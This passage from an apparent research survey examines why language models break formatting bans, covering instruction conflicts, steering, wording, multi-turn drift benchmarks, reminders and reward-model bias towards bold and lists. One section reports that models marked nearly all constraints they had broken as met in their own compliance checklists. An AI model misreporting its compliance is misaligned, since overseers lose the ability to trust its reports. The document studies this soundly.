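Freeburg accepts that reward training amplifies the em dash habit, and claims only that markdown explains where the habit came from. An obvious alternative is that raters like em dashes because they make prose sound educated. Freeburg replies that semicolons also sound educated but don't survive formatting bans in the same way, though the study didn't count them.

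Freeburg also admits that the theory is hard to falsify, because later training could have amplified the markdown habit in models that use many dashes and suppressed it in models that use few. The reward explanation needs fewer assumptions, at least for OpenAI's models. Either way, em dashes in an otherwise plain reply are weak evidence that a no-formatting instruction partly failed.

### Llama before and after tuning

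The tuned version of Llama used about 0.5 markdown features per 1,000 words, compared with 3.4 for the base model. This doesn't fit the theory that pretraining gives a model neutral prose and reward training then adds the bullets.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of reward training. Freeburg uses the usual term for it, "reinforcement learning from human feedback," to mean all training after the base model, including training on example replies. Meta's reward stage could have added formatting that another stage removed. Base models also don't really answer requests. A base model given "Write a 1000-word essay about" some topic might continue the text as a web page of essay advice, with headings.

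The numbers are also noisy. The same tuned model averaged 1.91 features per 1,000 words in the main test, more than three times its rate in this comparison, where Freeburg ran a compressed copy on a local computer. Both rates are below the base model's, so the drop may well be real, but its size is uncertain. Freeburg gave neither version a formatting ban in this comparison, so the results cover only default formatting.

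### When two instructions conflict

Another way to look for a built-in preference is to give a model two conflicting instructions. If it has no preference and ignores who gave each instruction, it should follow each about half the time. If it prefers one kind of output, it should follow the instruction for that kind more often, even when the two instructions swap places.

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) put one instruction in the system prompt and a conflicting one in the user's message, for example at least ten sentences against fewer than five. The models were supposed to follow the system prompt. Six models followed the instructions in 74.8–90.8% of replies when there was no conflict, but on average they obeyed the system prompt in only 9.6–45.8% of conflicts. They seldom pointed out the contradiction.

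Geng and colleagues then put both instructions in the user's message, where neither had priority, to see which one the models would follow. All six models tended to choose lower case over capitals, to write more than ten sentences, and to leave out a keyword when told both to include it and to avoid it. The researchers suggest that the tendency towards lower case comes from ordinary text in pretraining. So a model can have a tendency strong enough to decide a conflict even if no reward model taught it. None of the six pairs of instructions concerned markdown.

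*How Language Models Choose Sides* comes closer to testing layout. Its 41 pairs include numbered sections against flowing prose, bullets with sub-bullets against paragraphs only, and HTML emphasis tags against plain text. It tested eight models on each pair in both arrangements, using 50 tasks and 25 combinations of wording.

The study first tested each instruction without a conflicting one. Average compliance was above 94% for every model, whether the instruction was in the user's message or in the system prompt with the task in a separate message. This supports Freeburg's result and extends it to system prompts, which Freeburg did not use. The figure is a little high because, for rules scored on a sliding scale, such as the density of bullets, the researchers set the pass mark partly to get the best accuracy on these same replies. The average also covers all 41 pairs, most of which have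 nothing to do with layout.

When the system prompt and the user's message conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 8B to 96% for the most compliant model. To find out how much the system prompt's authority contributed, the study compared these rates with how often models followed the same instruction when both instructions were in the user's message. Placing the instruction in the system prompt raised compliance by 45 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B and 20 for gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it by 29 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 15 for Qwen2.5-7B.

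A developer who builds on one of the Llama models therefore can't rely on a system prompt that says "write prose" if users ask for numbered sections. Stronger wording might not help either. A system prompt that claimed absolute priority over the user raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points but did almost nothing for Llama 3.1 8B.

It remains unclear whether these models lean towards lists, because the study shows the results for individual pairs only as colours in a chart and publishes no win rate for numbered sections over prose. The particular instructions clearly mattered, since for Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier given only the pair, the wording and the arrangement predicted the winner with 80% accuracy (where 50% is guessing). A table of how often the formatted side won from each position would directly test for a formatting preference, and the researchers already have the data for it.

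### What happens to the losing instruction inside the model

A model that breaks a rule may have lost track of the rule, or it may still have the rule and fail to follow it. Researchers can look for the difference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* describes a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a model's activations. Just before Llama 3.1 8B began to write, the probe predicted which of the conflicting instructions it would follow with 97% accuracy, well above the 80% possible from the prompt's features alone. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b reached 95% and 93%. By themselves, these results show only that the activations encode the outcome, and the activations may no longer represent the instruction that the model doesn't follow.

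Steering gives better evidence. The researchers chose a fixed vector to push Llama 3.1 8B towards following the system prompt, and added it to the activations in one layer while the model wrote its reply. Across the four pairs they tried, system-prompt compliance rose from 13.2% to 53.0% of usable replies, meaning those that weren't broken or repetitive.

One of the four pairs was bulleted lists against numbered lists. With the same vector, the model mostly wrote bulleted lists when the system prompt specified bullets and numbered lists when it specified numbers. The information about which kind of list to write had to come from the prompt, so the losing instruction was still available and the model could act on it.

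The other pairs are less convincing. Steering worked only when the system prompt specified plain English rather than JSON (a strict data format), or present tense rather than past, so the vector may just have pushed the model towards one style in each pair. Stronger steering also produced repetition and evasive answers, and the experiment covered only one model. But the list result fits Kruthof's finding that models can restate a constraint accurately and still break it.

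Rana's test on forbidden words similarly found that when the obvious answer was very likely, the model's attention to the ban was nearly the same whether or not it then obeyed. The ban cut the forbidden word's probability by an average of 0.90 in answers that obeyed, but by only 0.19 in failures. The difference between the two groups appeared in the last six of the model's 28 layers. So the model took in the ban in both cases, but in the failures the ban had too little effect on the final choice of word.

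Individual format instructions also change a model's activations in recognisable ways. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, compared a model's activations on the same requests with and without an instruction, then averaged the differences to get a vector for that instruction. The vector for "bullet list" made bullet characters and asterisks more likely. When they added such vectors to four small models with no written instruction, the share of replies in the intended format rose from about 10% to about 30%. For two of the models, the vectors also improved compliance with instructions already in the prompt.

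An obvious next experiment would be to subtract the bullet vector while a user's ban on lists is in force. If the lists disappeared and the answers stayed good, a developer could enforce the ban without relying on the model to obey it. This might be difficult, because *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) warns that too much steering makes the text worse, and proposes adjusting its strength at every step. Most ChatGPT or Claude users couldn't try this, because it requires access to the model's internals.

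### "No lists" or "write in paragraphs"?

Vendors advise developers to describe the text they want instead of forbidding markdown. No published experiment seems to compare "no lists" with "write in paragraphs" on the same tasks. Freeburg's instruction used both, so its success doesn't show which works better.

The closest evidence comes from tests of other rules. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, worded rules about word counts, keywords and JSON in several ways without changing what counted as a correct reply. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, gave coding assistants a rule about adding a marker comment to every function they changed. The table shows how often the models complied.

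| Rule and models | Direct wording | "Do not" or "never" | "Avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact word count, 11 models | 49.5% | 39.0% | 28.9% |
| Keyword exactly once, 6 models | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| Between 8 and 12 words, 6 models | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| JSON and nothing else, 6 models | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |
| Marker comment, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 70.7% | not tested |
| Marker comment, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 17.3% | not tested |

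Direct wording usually worked better, sometimes by a very large margin. But it did worse on the JSON rule, the only rule in the table about the structure of the whole reply. A ban on lists is arguably at least as similar to the JSON rule as to a word count, so these results don't settle whether direct wording would work better for "no lists".

Negative wording may not be the main cause of the losses. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the direct version, while a positive sentence that put the number at the end lost 18.2 points, nearly as much as the worst "avoid" wording in the same comparison. Zhan and colleagues point out that the negative wordings also differ in length and word order. People understood the instruction in all its versions. For every wording, at least 90% of the human judgements were that it required exactly N words.

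The comment rule has the same weakness, since Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one direct and one negative wording. Their negative version was also a roundabout request: "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment". A ban on lists is simpler and requires the model to leave something out. For Claude Opus 5, the difference between direct and negative wording was not statistically significant, so the more capable model may be less sensitive to phrasing.

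Their experiment is more useful on two other points of style. Giving a reason for the rule, as Anthropic recommends, made no real difference to Opus 5. It lowered Sonnet 5's compliance from 71.6% to 49.4% but raised that of the open model gpt-oss-120b from 6.7% to 20.4%. Rules that began with "if" did worse than direct ones in all three models where wording made a significant difference. Anthropic's own formatting clause applies only if the user asks for minimal formatting, but a developer whose service can never display markdown doesn't need that condition.

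A proper test of positive and negative formatting instructions would first have to make them mean the same thing. "Write in paragraphs" allows bold words and perhaps a heading, while "no lists, headers or bold" allows neither, so comparing them would confuse the effect of negative wording with the effect of asking for less formatting. "Write only plain, unformatted paragraphs" would be a closer match for the negative instruction. The test should also use questions that models normally answer with lists. On Freeburg's essays, nearly every model already scored zero violations, so no wording could have improved those scores.

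## Tests over long conversations

In Freeburg's essay test, almost every model obeyed a ban on markdown placed next to the task. Forum users describe assistants that obeyed for a few messages and then went back to lists, which a test of single replies can't reproduce. In 2026, several groups gave models a standing instruction and checked whether they still followed it many turns later. Their results seem to conflict, since one test found a large loss of accuracy over 50 turns and another found no loss between 4 and 10 turns.

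### Fifty turns under one instruction

Canaverde and colleagues built *SEQUOR* from requests that people typed into two public chatbot sites in 2023. They extracted 1,446 constraints, such as "Don't use any pronouns" and "Write 2 paragraphs." They also took 200 user profiles from the Persona Hub dataset and had a language model write 50 questions for each. In the simplest version of the test, the first message states one constraint for the whole conversation, and the other 49 messages only ask questions. Six more versions change the number of constraints or when they appear, for a total of 1,400 conversations. The tested models wrote every reply themselves, and an AI judge, GPT-oss-120B, checked each one.

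The table shows how much per-turn accuracy changed between turn 1 and turn 50, in percentage points, for six of the eleven models.

| Model | One constraint | Three from the start | Up to three, added ten turns apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | −4.5 | −16.5 | −40.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −10.5 | −24.4 | −40.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | −12.5 | −28.5 | −71.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −16.0 | −33.0 | −50.0 |
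| GPT-oss-120B | −35.5 | −41.5 | −59.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | −54.5 | −62.0 | −93.5 |
| Average of all eleven | −26.1 | −37.5 | −65.4 |

The researchers report these drops with a percent sign, but the drops are in percentage points, calculated by subtracting the first turn's accuracy from the last turn's. A model that fell from 90% to 64% would have lost 26 points, or 29% of its original accuracy. The "more than 11%" in the paper's summary is close to the result for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model overall, which lost up to 12 points in the versions where constraints didn't accumulate, while the average model lost more than twice as much.

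When constraints were added one at a time, the average loss was 63 points across the two schedules tested. That figure exaggerates the drift, because a model had one constraint to meet at turn 1 and three at turn 50. The version with three constraints from the start is a fairer comparison, and its average loss was 38 points.

Some of the failures may have occurred because the model could no longer see the constraint. GPT-oss-120B's conversations averaged 95,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied a lot in length, while most of the tested models can read between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens at once. When a conversation grew too long, the researchers dropped its oldest part, which in the simplest version of the test contained the only statement of the constraint. But accuracy also fell by 27 points in a mixed version where every active constraint had appeared within the last 15 turns.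 Missing text is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although the number of constraints also varied in that version.

The judge also wrongly marked 11.5% of replies written to obey a constraint as violations. These errors would lower measured accuracy at every turn, but they would produce a decline only if they became more common later in the conversation.

In some versions of the test, the user cancelled the old constraint and gave a new one every five or ten turns. Each time, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. So a long conversation alone doesn't stop a model from following an instruction it has just received, and the later questions weren't simply harder. After each new constraint, however, accuracy often fell faster than it had after turn 1.

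### Constraints that go against the default

Canaverde and colleagues removed constraints that models satisfy anyway, such as "Answer in proper English." They had four small models answer 100 questions with no constraint in the prompt, and kept a constraint only if each of three AI judges found that at least 70% of the answers broke it.

Because of this filter, a model that fails in SEQUOR has often gone back to its default behavior, such as using pronouns, just as the assistants in the forum complaints went back to using lists. Without the filter, a model could score well at turn 50 on a constraint it had stopped following long before, because its normal answers happened to satisfy the constraint. A ban on lists would pass the filter only if the small models used lists in at least 70% of their answers.

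None of the example constraints printed in the paper is a plain ban on lists or markdown. The closest is a request not to "numerate every task, subtask or phase", which is grouped with requests for a biblical tone and a single paragraph. Other examples ask for more formatting, such as facts in bullet points or a title and number for each paragraph. The paper reports results by model and version but not by type of constraint, so the 26-point average combines layout constraints with requests for rhymes, Russian and sarcasm. Bans on formatting could hold up better or worse than that average.

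### No loss between four and ten turns

Xu and colleagues published ComplexIF in November 2026 and found no such decline. They scored 14 models on the final reply of conversations with 4 to 10 user turns. On the tasks that a program checks, the share solved rose by 0.53 points with each extra turn, but the standard error was 0.46, so the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Models were also as good at keeping constraints from the opening message as those from just before the final reply.

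The number of constraints did matter. If a model meets each constraint with probability $q$, and its failures are independent, it meets all $k$ of them with probability $q^k$. The table compares the results with this prediction, taking $q$ to be the average success rate for one constraint.

| Constraints in the task | Independent failures would give | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% | 33.4% |
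| 2 | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 12.5% |

Models did much better than they would have if they failed each constraint independently. Xu and colleagues report smaller gaps in their version of this comparison, about 3 points for two constraints and 6 for three. Those gaps fit if $q$ is instead the share of individual constraints that models met within the longer tasks, which was about 40% with two constraints and 38% with three. With either definition of $q$, failures tend to fall in the same tasks, which Xu and colleagues attribute to some tasks making every constraint in them hard to meet.

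Failures would probably cluster even more for a ban on lists, headers and bold, because models often put a bold label on each item in a bulleted list. A model that obeyed each of the three bans in 90% of replies would obey all three in 73% of replies if the failures were independent, and in 90% if they always occurred together.

### Why the two results differ

ComplexIF covers a much shorter stretch of conversation. SEQUOR's average loss with one constraint, if spread evenly over 49 steps, is 0.53 points per turn, or about 3 points over the six turns between ComplexIF's shortest and longest conversations. The 95% confidence interval for ComplexIF's slope runs from a loss of 0.37 points per turn to a gain of 1.43, so it narrowly excludes a loss of 0.53. But ComplexIF's models solved only about a quarter of the tasks to begin with. If they lost the same proportion of their accuracy as SEQUOR's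 models, they would decline by roughly 0.2 points per turn, which the test couldn't have detected. ComplexIF is therefore good evidence against a collapse within ten messages, but only weak evidence against a slow decline.

The constraints are also very different. Xu and colleagues took theirs from IFBench, a set of deliberately difficult rules that a program can check. One requires the last word of each sentence to be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 failed it in a poem because one sentence ended with "sea" and the next began with "Sea-light". Another asks for 26 sentences that start with the letters A to Z in order, and 12 of the 14 models never managed it. These failures reflect a lack of precision, and a model that can't meet a constraint at turn 4 can't do much worse by turn 10. Avoiding lists is easy for a model but goes against a habit, and in that respect it is more like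 following SEQUOR's constraints.

The third difference is who wrote the earlier replies. In ComplexIF, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them in advance, and in the example Xu and colleagues print, those replies follow the rules. The tested model could therefore do well by continuing the pattern. In SEQUOR, each model read its own earlier replies, including any that broke the rules. If models imitate earlier replies, ComplexIF's design hides drift, while SEQUOR's amplifies it. Nobody seems to have tested the same constraints with both kinds of history, so the size of the effect is unknown.

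Other tests suggest that the choice of model matters as much as the length of the conversation. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models one standing rule and counted a reply as a success only if it followed the rule and answered the question. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 64% to 54%, while the other six, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, lost at most 4 points.

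Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, did far worse in *StateWise* (2026), following 88.7% of the constraints in force at turn 1 and only 65.3% at turn 8. Its compliance fell about as much in seven turns as the average model's did over 49 turns in SEQUOR. However, the *StateWise* test was harder than following one fixed rule, because users also changed and withdrew constraints. Someone who complained about a weaker model in 2024 and someone who sees no problem with a strong one in 2026 could both be right.

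### Restating a rule while breaking it

Kruthof tested whether models break instructions because they have lost track of them. The test, DriftBench, starts with a research brief with five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget limit. Over six turns, the user sends messages like "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component" to push the model to improve its proposal. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the constraints, so the question couldn't influence the original conversation.

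Kruthof's main measure is the "knows but violates" rate, the share of runs in which the final proposal stretches or breaks a constraint even though the model had restated the brief's rules with at least 80% accuracy. The rate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and from 42.1% to 98.7% with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

The judges differ so much because most cases are borderline. Under the Claude judge, 91.1% of the runs that counted had only stretched a constraint. Human raters found an outright violation in 7.7% of proposals written in a single reply and 36.6% of those written under pressure. The effect is real, but rates above 90% overstate it. Tests of a formatting ban mostly avoid this problem because a program can count the bullets.

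The content of the user's messages affected adherence more than the number of turns did. On a scale from 0 to 4, adherence to the constraints averaged 3.77 in single replies, 3.66 after six turns in which the user only wrote "Continue", and 3.45 after six turns of pressure. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of imperfect replies rose from 42.1% to 78.9% at turn 2, when the user first applied pressure, and then levelled off, which doesn't fit a gradual loss of the constraints' influence. In a conversation with a formatting ban, requests to compare five options or to add more detail might have a similar effect, because both invite a list.

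The models' reports on their own compliance were also unreliable. Kruthof asked for a checklist of the constraints at the end, and these checklists included 229 of the constraints that the models had stretched or broken. The models marked 223 of these as met and none as broken. Asking an assistant whether it followed the formatting rules is therefore probably a poor way to find out.

Zhu and Yuan found the same pattern with simpler rules. In 70 of the 79 failures they recorded (88.6%), the model could still state the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the share was still 84.4% without it.

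Tests that ask the model about the instruction show that it was still available, but not how much it influenced the model's other answers. The instruction is in the model's input, and a direct question about it makes repeating it the obvious response. When the model answers an unrelated question, such as one about compost, the instruction is one of many things in the conversation that can affect the answer.

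### What reminders do

OpenAI's advice to repeat markdown instructions every few messages assumes that a reminder restores their effect. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested reminders with three open models. In one experiment, the models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. At each turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, which stood in for a model that keeps to its goal:

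$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

Here $q_t$ is the tested model's probability distribution at turn $t$ and $p_t$ is GPT-4.1's. The divergence $D_t$ is zero if the two are identical and grows as they differ more.

Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence from GPT-4.1 by 6–12%, and an AI judge's average rating of the replies rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. Both averages include the three turns before the first reminder, so they probably understate the effect on the later turns. But a model can word its replies differently from GPT-4.1 and still follow every instruction, so divergence doesn't always mean that the model disobeyed.

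There is less evidence that a reminder restores compliance with explicit rules. Dongre and colleagues also had models rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points, in an academic tone and within a word limit, while the user asked for changes that conflicted with these rules. In their one worked example, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 170 and then 160 words against a limit of 130, and 125 after a reminder. It kept to three bullets throughout, so the example doesn't show whether a reminder can correct formatting. The example also seems to be an illustration rather than a transcript, because the printed replies are far shorter than their stated word counts.

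Across this rewriting task, Dongre and colleagues estimated the level around which divergence settles. They fitted a line to its changes from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$$

With reminders, the level at which divergence settles, $-a/b$, fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version. The researchers interpret a negative $b$ as a force that pulls the model back after it has drifted. However, several estimates of $b$ are close to −1, which would also happen if divergence varied at random around a constant average, since an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. The data fit a model with a steady error rate at least as well as one that drifts and recovers.

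Zhu and Yuan measured the effect on compliance more directly by restating the rule after a failure and checking whether the model then followed it. Compliance fully recovered after 25 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 47 failures, 9 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 12, 5 of GPT-5.4's 7, and both of GPT-5.4-mini's. There was no comparison in which the model tried again without the reminder, so the reminder may not have caused all of these recoveries.

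Kruthof instead had the models restate the brief after turns 2 and 4. The table shows the "knows but violates" rate for the five models with published figures. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all of them except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which GPT-5.4 judged, so Sonnet's rates aren't comparable with the rest.

| Model | Pressure only | With the brief restated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% |
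| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 86.8% |

Restating the brief helped Qwen3-235B considerably, Sonnet somewhat and the others little or not at all. The user kept pushing afterwards, which may have undone some of the benefit.

The effect of a reminder also depends on whether the developer or the model writes it. When *StateWise* had Llama-3.1-8B write out the current rules before each answer, the share of rules the model followed fell by 21 points. Its summaries matched the actual rules only 0.3% of the time, because it left some out and invented others. Developers should therefore insert the original wording rather than rely on a small model to recall it.

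An assistant can break an instruction even when it is accurately reminded of it. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which the user asks that every reply begin with the letter r. A system that kept this rule explicit in its input still broke it at turn 4, but followed it at turn 10, where an ordinary system failed. This is a single conversation, but it is consistent with the mixed results elsewhere.

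Reminders can also become outdated. Zhu and Yuan tested what happens when the user changes a rule but the software keeps reminding the model of the old one. The models followed the old rule in 74.3% of cases, and in none when the software updated its reminder. An app that adds "no lists" to every message would cause this problem as soon as a user asked for a list.

### Fading attention

One proposed cause of drift is that the instruction gets less of the model's attention as the conversation grows. Attention is the step in which a language model combines information from earlier tokens to compute the next one. Each earlier token gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so any weight on new text leaves less for the instruction. If every token had the same weight, an instruction of $m$ tokens in a conversation of $t$ tokens would get $m/t$ of the total. A 20-token instruction would get 4%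 of the attention in a 500-token conversation and 0.05% after 40,000 tokens, about the average length of a SEQUOR conversation.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that models followed their system prompts less closely within a few rounds of conversation. They proposed that this happens because the models' attention to the prompt declines. They tracked attention in LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. In the part of the model they show, the share of attention going to the system prompt dropped sharply from one turn to the next and stayed roughly level within each reply. But attention to the prompt and adherence to it can decline together without one causing the other, and LLaMA2-7B could read only 4,096 tokens, far fewer than current models can.

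More recent work partly supports the idea. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) derives the same dilution mathematically and reports a causal experiment that also suggests fading. However, according to the paper, attention weights are an unreliable measure of how much information gets through, because some tokens attract a lot of weight without contributing anything specific. Consistent with this, attention to the ban in Rana's tests on forbidden words was almost the same whether or not the model obeyed.

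Simple dilution also doesn't fit SEQUOR's results. A new constraint at turn 41 is a tiny part of a long conversation, so if models weighted all the text equally, accuracy would be poor straight away and then change little. Instead, models followed the new constraint about as well as they had at turn 1, then got worse quickly over the next few turns. Models may give extra weight to the latest message, in which case an instruction would lose most of that weight as soon as other messages followed it.

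Models can also keep following old instructions after the user withdraws them. *Dead Text or Binding Clause?* (Zhu, 2026) tests this with conversations in which the user asks a coding model to add several extra functions to a program and later withdraws one of the requests. With eight such requests, Qwen3-8B still wrote the withdrawn function in about 40% of cases, though stronger models didn't. The conversations contained no earlier replies, so the model wasn't copying its own code. The withdrawn request affected the answer from several turns back, and its effect didn't detectably grow or fade with distance. Requests to add something therefore don't always lose influence as a conversation gets longer.

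### Copying earlier replies

The other proposed cause is that the model imitates its own earlier replies, in which case a single formatted reply could lead to lasting reversion. The best evidence that a model's own replies can make its later answers worse comes from questions about videos. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) deleted all the model's earlier replies, kept the user's messages, and had the model write the final answer again. Accuracy rose in all six models, by 2.4 to 12.1 points. Deleting text also moves the user's messages closer to the answer, so the researchers repeated the test on five models by hiding the replies without changing the position of the remaining text. The gains were about the same. Incorrect earlier replies also made later answers more likely to be wrong.

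This is good evidence of a causal effect, but it concerns wrong answers about videos rather than formatting. The earlier replies also accounted for only part of the accuracy lost in conversation. Restating the information at the final turn, with the old replies still in place, raised accuracy by 1.6 to 11.7 points. That suggests both mechanisms can operate at once, and that a reminder can help even when the model's own mistakes are still in the conversation.

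*DIAL* (2026) tests a method that pushes a model towards a requested quality by changing its internal computation at every token, so the push is as strong at turn 10 as at turn 1. The method still worked less well on turns 2–10 of a conversation than on the same requests asked alone. The earlier turns must therefore have counteracted the push, perhaps because the model was imitating them or because the training used only single replies. A version trained with earlier turns in its input did much better, scoring at least 1.33 on every turn, compared with 0.75 at turn 10 for the original.

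The closest study on formatting is *IHDec* (2026), in which the system prompt and the user give conflicting instructions. Models followed the system prompt less well in multi-turn conversations than in single exchanges, and worst when the user had contradicted it twice. *IHDec* largely attributes this to the conversation history, which reinforces the format the user asked for. But that history contains both the user's competing request and the model's reply to it, so the model may have been obeying the user rather than copying its earlier reply. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that leaves formatted replies in the history without any request for formatting.

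### Formatting rules over many turns

Zhu and Yuan come closest to measuring formatting separately. One of their five types of rule concerns format. For example, a model is told to write every reply as exactly three bullet points and is then asked questions that invite longer answers. They give the average success rate on format rules as 91.4% in one place and 85.5% in another, so the exact rate is uncertain. When models failed, they sometimes acknowledged the required format and then added an unrequested introduction.

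A follow-up test checked six of the models, excluding Gemini 3.1 Pro, at turns 12, 30 and 50. They complied in 94.4%, 95.8% and 90.3% of the 72 replies at each length. The drop after turn 30 amounts to four replies. Five of the seven failures at turn 50 were counting mistakes, so at most two broke format rules. Given one clear format rule, these recent models mostly still followed it after 50 turns.

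This is encouraging for anyone who wants three bullet points, but it may not carry over to someone who wants none. A model's tendency to write lists helps it somewhat in following a rule that requires bullets, but works against a ban on lists at every turn. Gemini 2.5's missing titles and OpenAI's warning about GPT-5 show that requested formatting can disappear too, so this tendency isn't the only factor.

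None of these tests reports how often models follow a ban on lists, headers and bold from turn to turn when their own earlier replies are in the context. The evidence for this failure in long conversations is still mostly users' accounts. SEQUOR makes those accounts more believable because it shows that many models return to their defaults over a long conversation. However, its average can't be used as a failure rate for formatting bans.

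## Whether reward models and human votes favour formatting over the instruction

Tests of chat models show how often they break instructions, but not whether reward training causes this. A reward model may give higher scores to bullet points in general and still give them lower scores when the user has banned them, in which case training would teach the assistant to obey. The simplest version of the theory that assistants learn a formatting habit from reward training requires a reward model that raises an answer's score more for formatting than it lowers it for disobedience.

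### The bonus for formatting and the cost of disobeying

In reward training, developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. Training then tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the trained one. The penalty is the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ between the two models, multiplied by $\beta$. The model that maximises this quantity gives each answer a probability of

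$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Now suppose the prompt contains a ban on formatting. Every formatted answer earns a bonus $b$ for its looks and loses $c$ for breaking the instruction, and the answers are otherwise equally good. If the starting model formats with probability $p_0$ under the ban, the trained model formats with probability $p$, where

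$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{b-c}{\beta}\right)$$

The table shows the results for $\beta = 0.1$. A starting rate of 5% might suit an essay, and 50% might suit a request for the five best laptops.

| Formatting rate before reward training | $b - c = 0.2$ | $b - c = 0$ | $b - c = -0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% | 12% |

A reward model can therefore penalise disobedience and still train an assistant to disobey, if $c$ is smaller than $b$. The last column also shows that an assistant can keep breaking the ban even after training that discouraged doing so, because its formatting habit was so strong at the start.

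A difference of 0.2 is small. Standard reward model training sets the gap between two answers' scores to the log odds that raters prefer the first. If raters choose the formatted answer that breaks the instruction 55% of the time, the gap is $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$, and if they choose it 45% of the time, the gap is −0.2. So a shift of ten percentage points in the votes is enough to move the formatting rate from 0.7% to 28%.

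With a smaller $\beta$, the sign of $b - c$ almost entirely determines the outcome. At $\beta = 0.01$, a difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 500 million. Real training stops long before the odds change that much, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

The formula also treats every prompt separately, which a real model can't do. If few training prompts mention formatting, the model may learn to format from the rest and keep doing it when a prompt forbids it. It could equally learn to follow instructions in general and so obey formatting bans too. Tests of reward models can't detect either effect, because they measure only the reward model's scores.

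### How much reward models like formatting

There is good evidence that $b$ is positive for many reward models when the prompt doesn't mention formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took chat answers that contained bold text or lists and made copies without that formatting. They had GPT-4 and several open models compare 200 such pairs for each kind of formatting. An unbiased judge would prefer the formatted version about half the time.

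| Judge | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.25% | 88.75% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98% | 50.5% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 50% |

These percentages don't measure the size of $b$. A reward model that always scored the bold version 0.01 higher would prefer it 100% of the time but would barely change the assistant at $\beta = 0.1$. The results also vary a lot. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities of an answer separately, strongly favours bold but is neutral about lists, and Zephyr slightly prefers text without bold.

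Zhang and colleagues studied human preferences using about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The voters also favoured bold and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4 did. But the answers came from different models, so they differed in much more than formatting. The winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160, so some voters may have liked the extra detail rather than the layout.

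Very little data is enough to create the bias. Zhang and colleagues removed the pairs with bold or lists from a set of training data, and a reward model trained on the rest preferred lists 51% of the time. They then added at most about 500 pairs in which the list version won, equal to 0.7% of the data, and the preference for lists rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of bold examples raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

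Chat models trained on such reward models formatted more. The increase was larger when the chat model kept writing new answers for the reward model to score during training than when it learned from a fixed set. One chat model formatted more even after training on the reward model without any planted examples.

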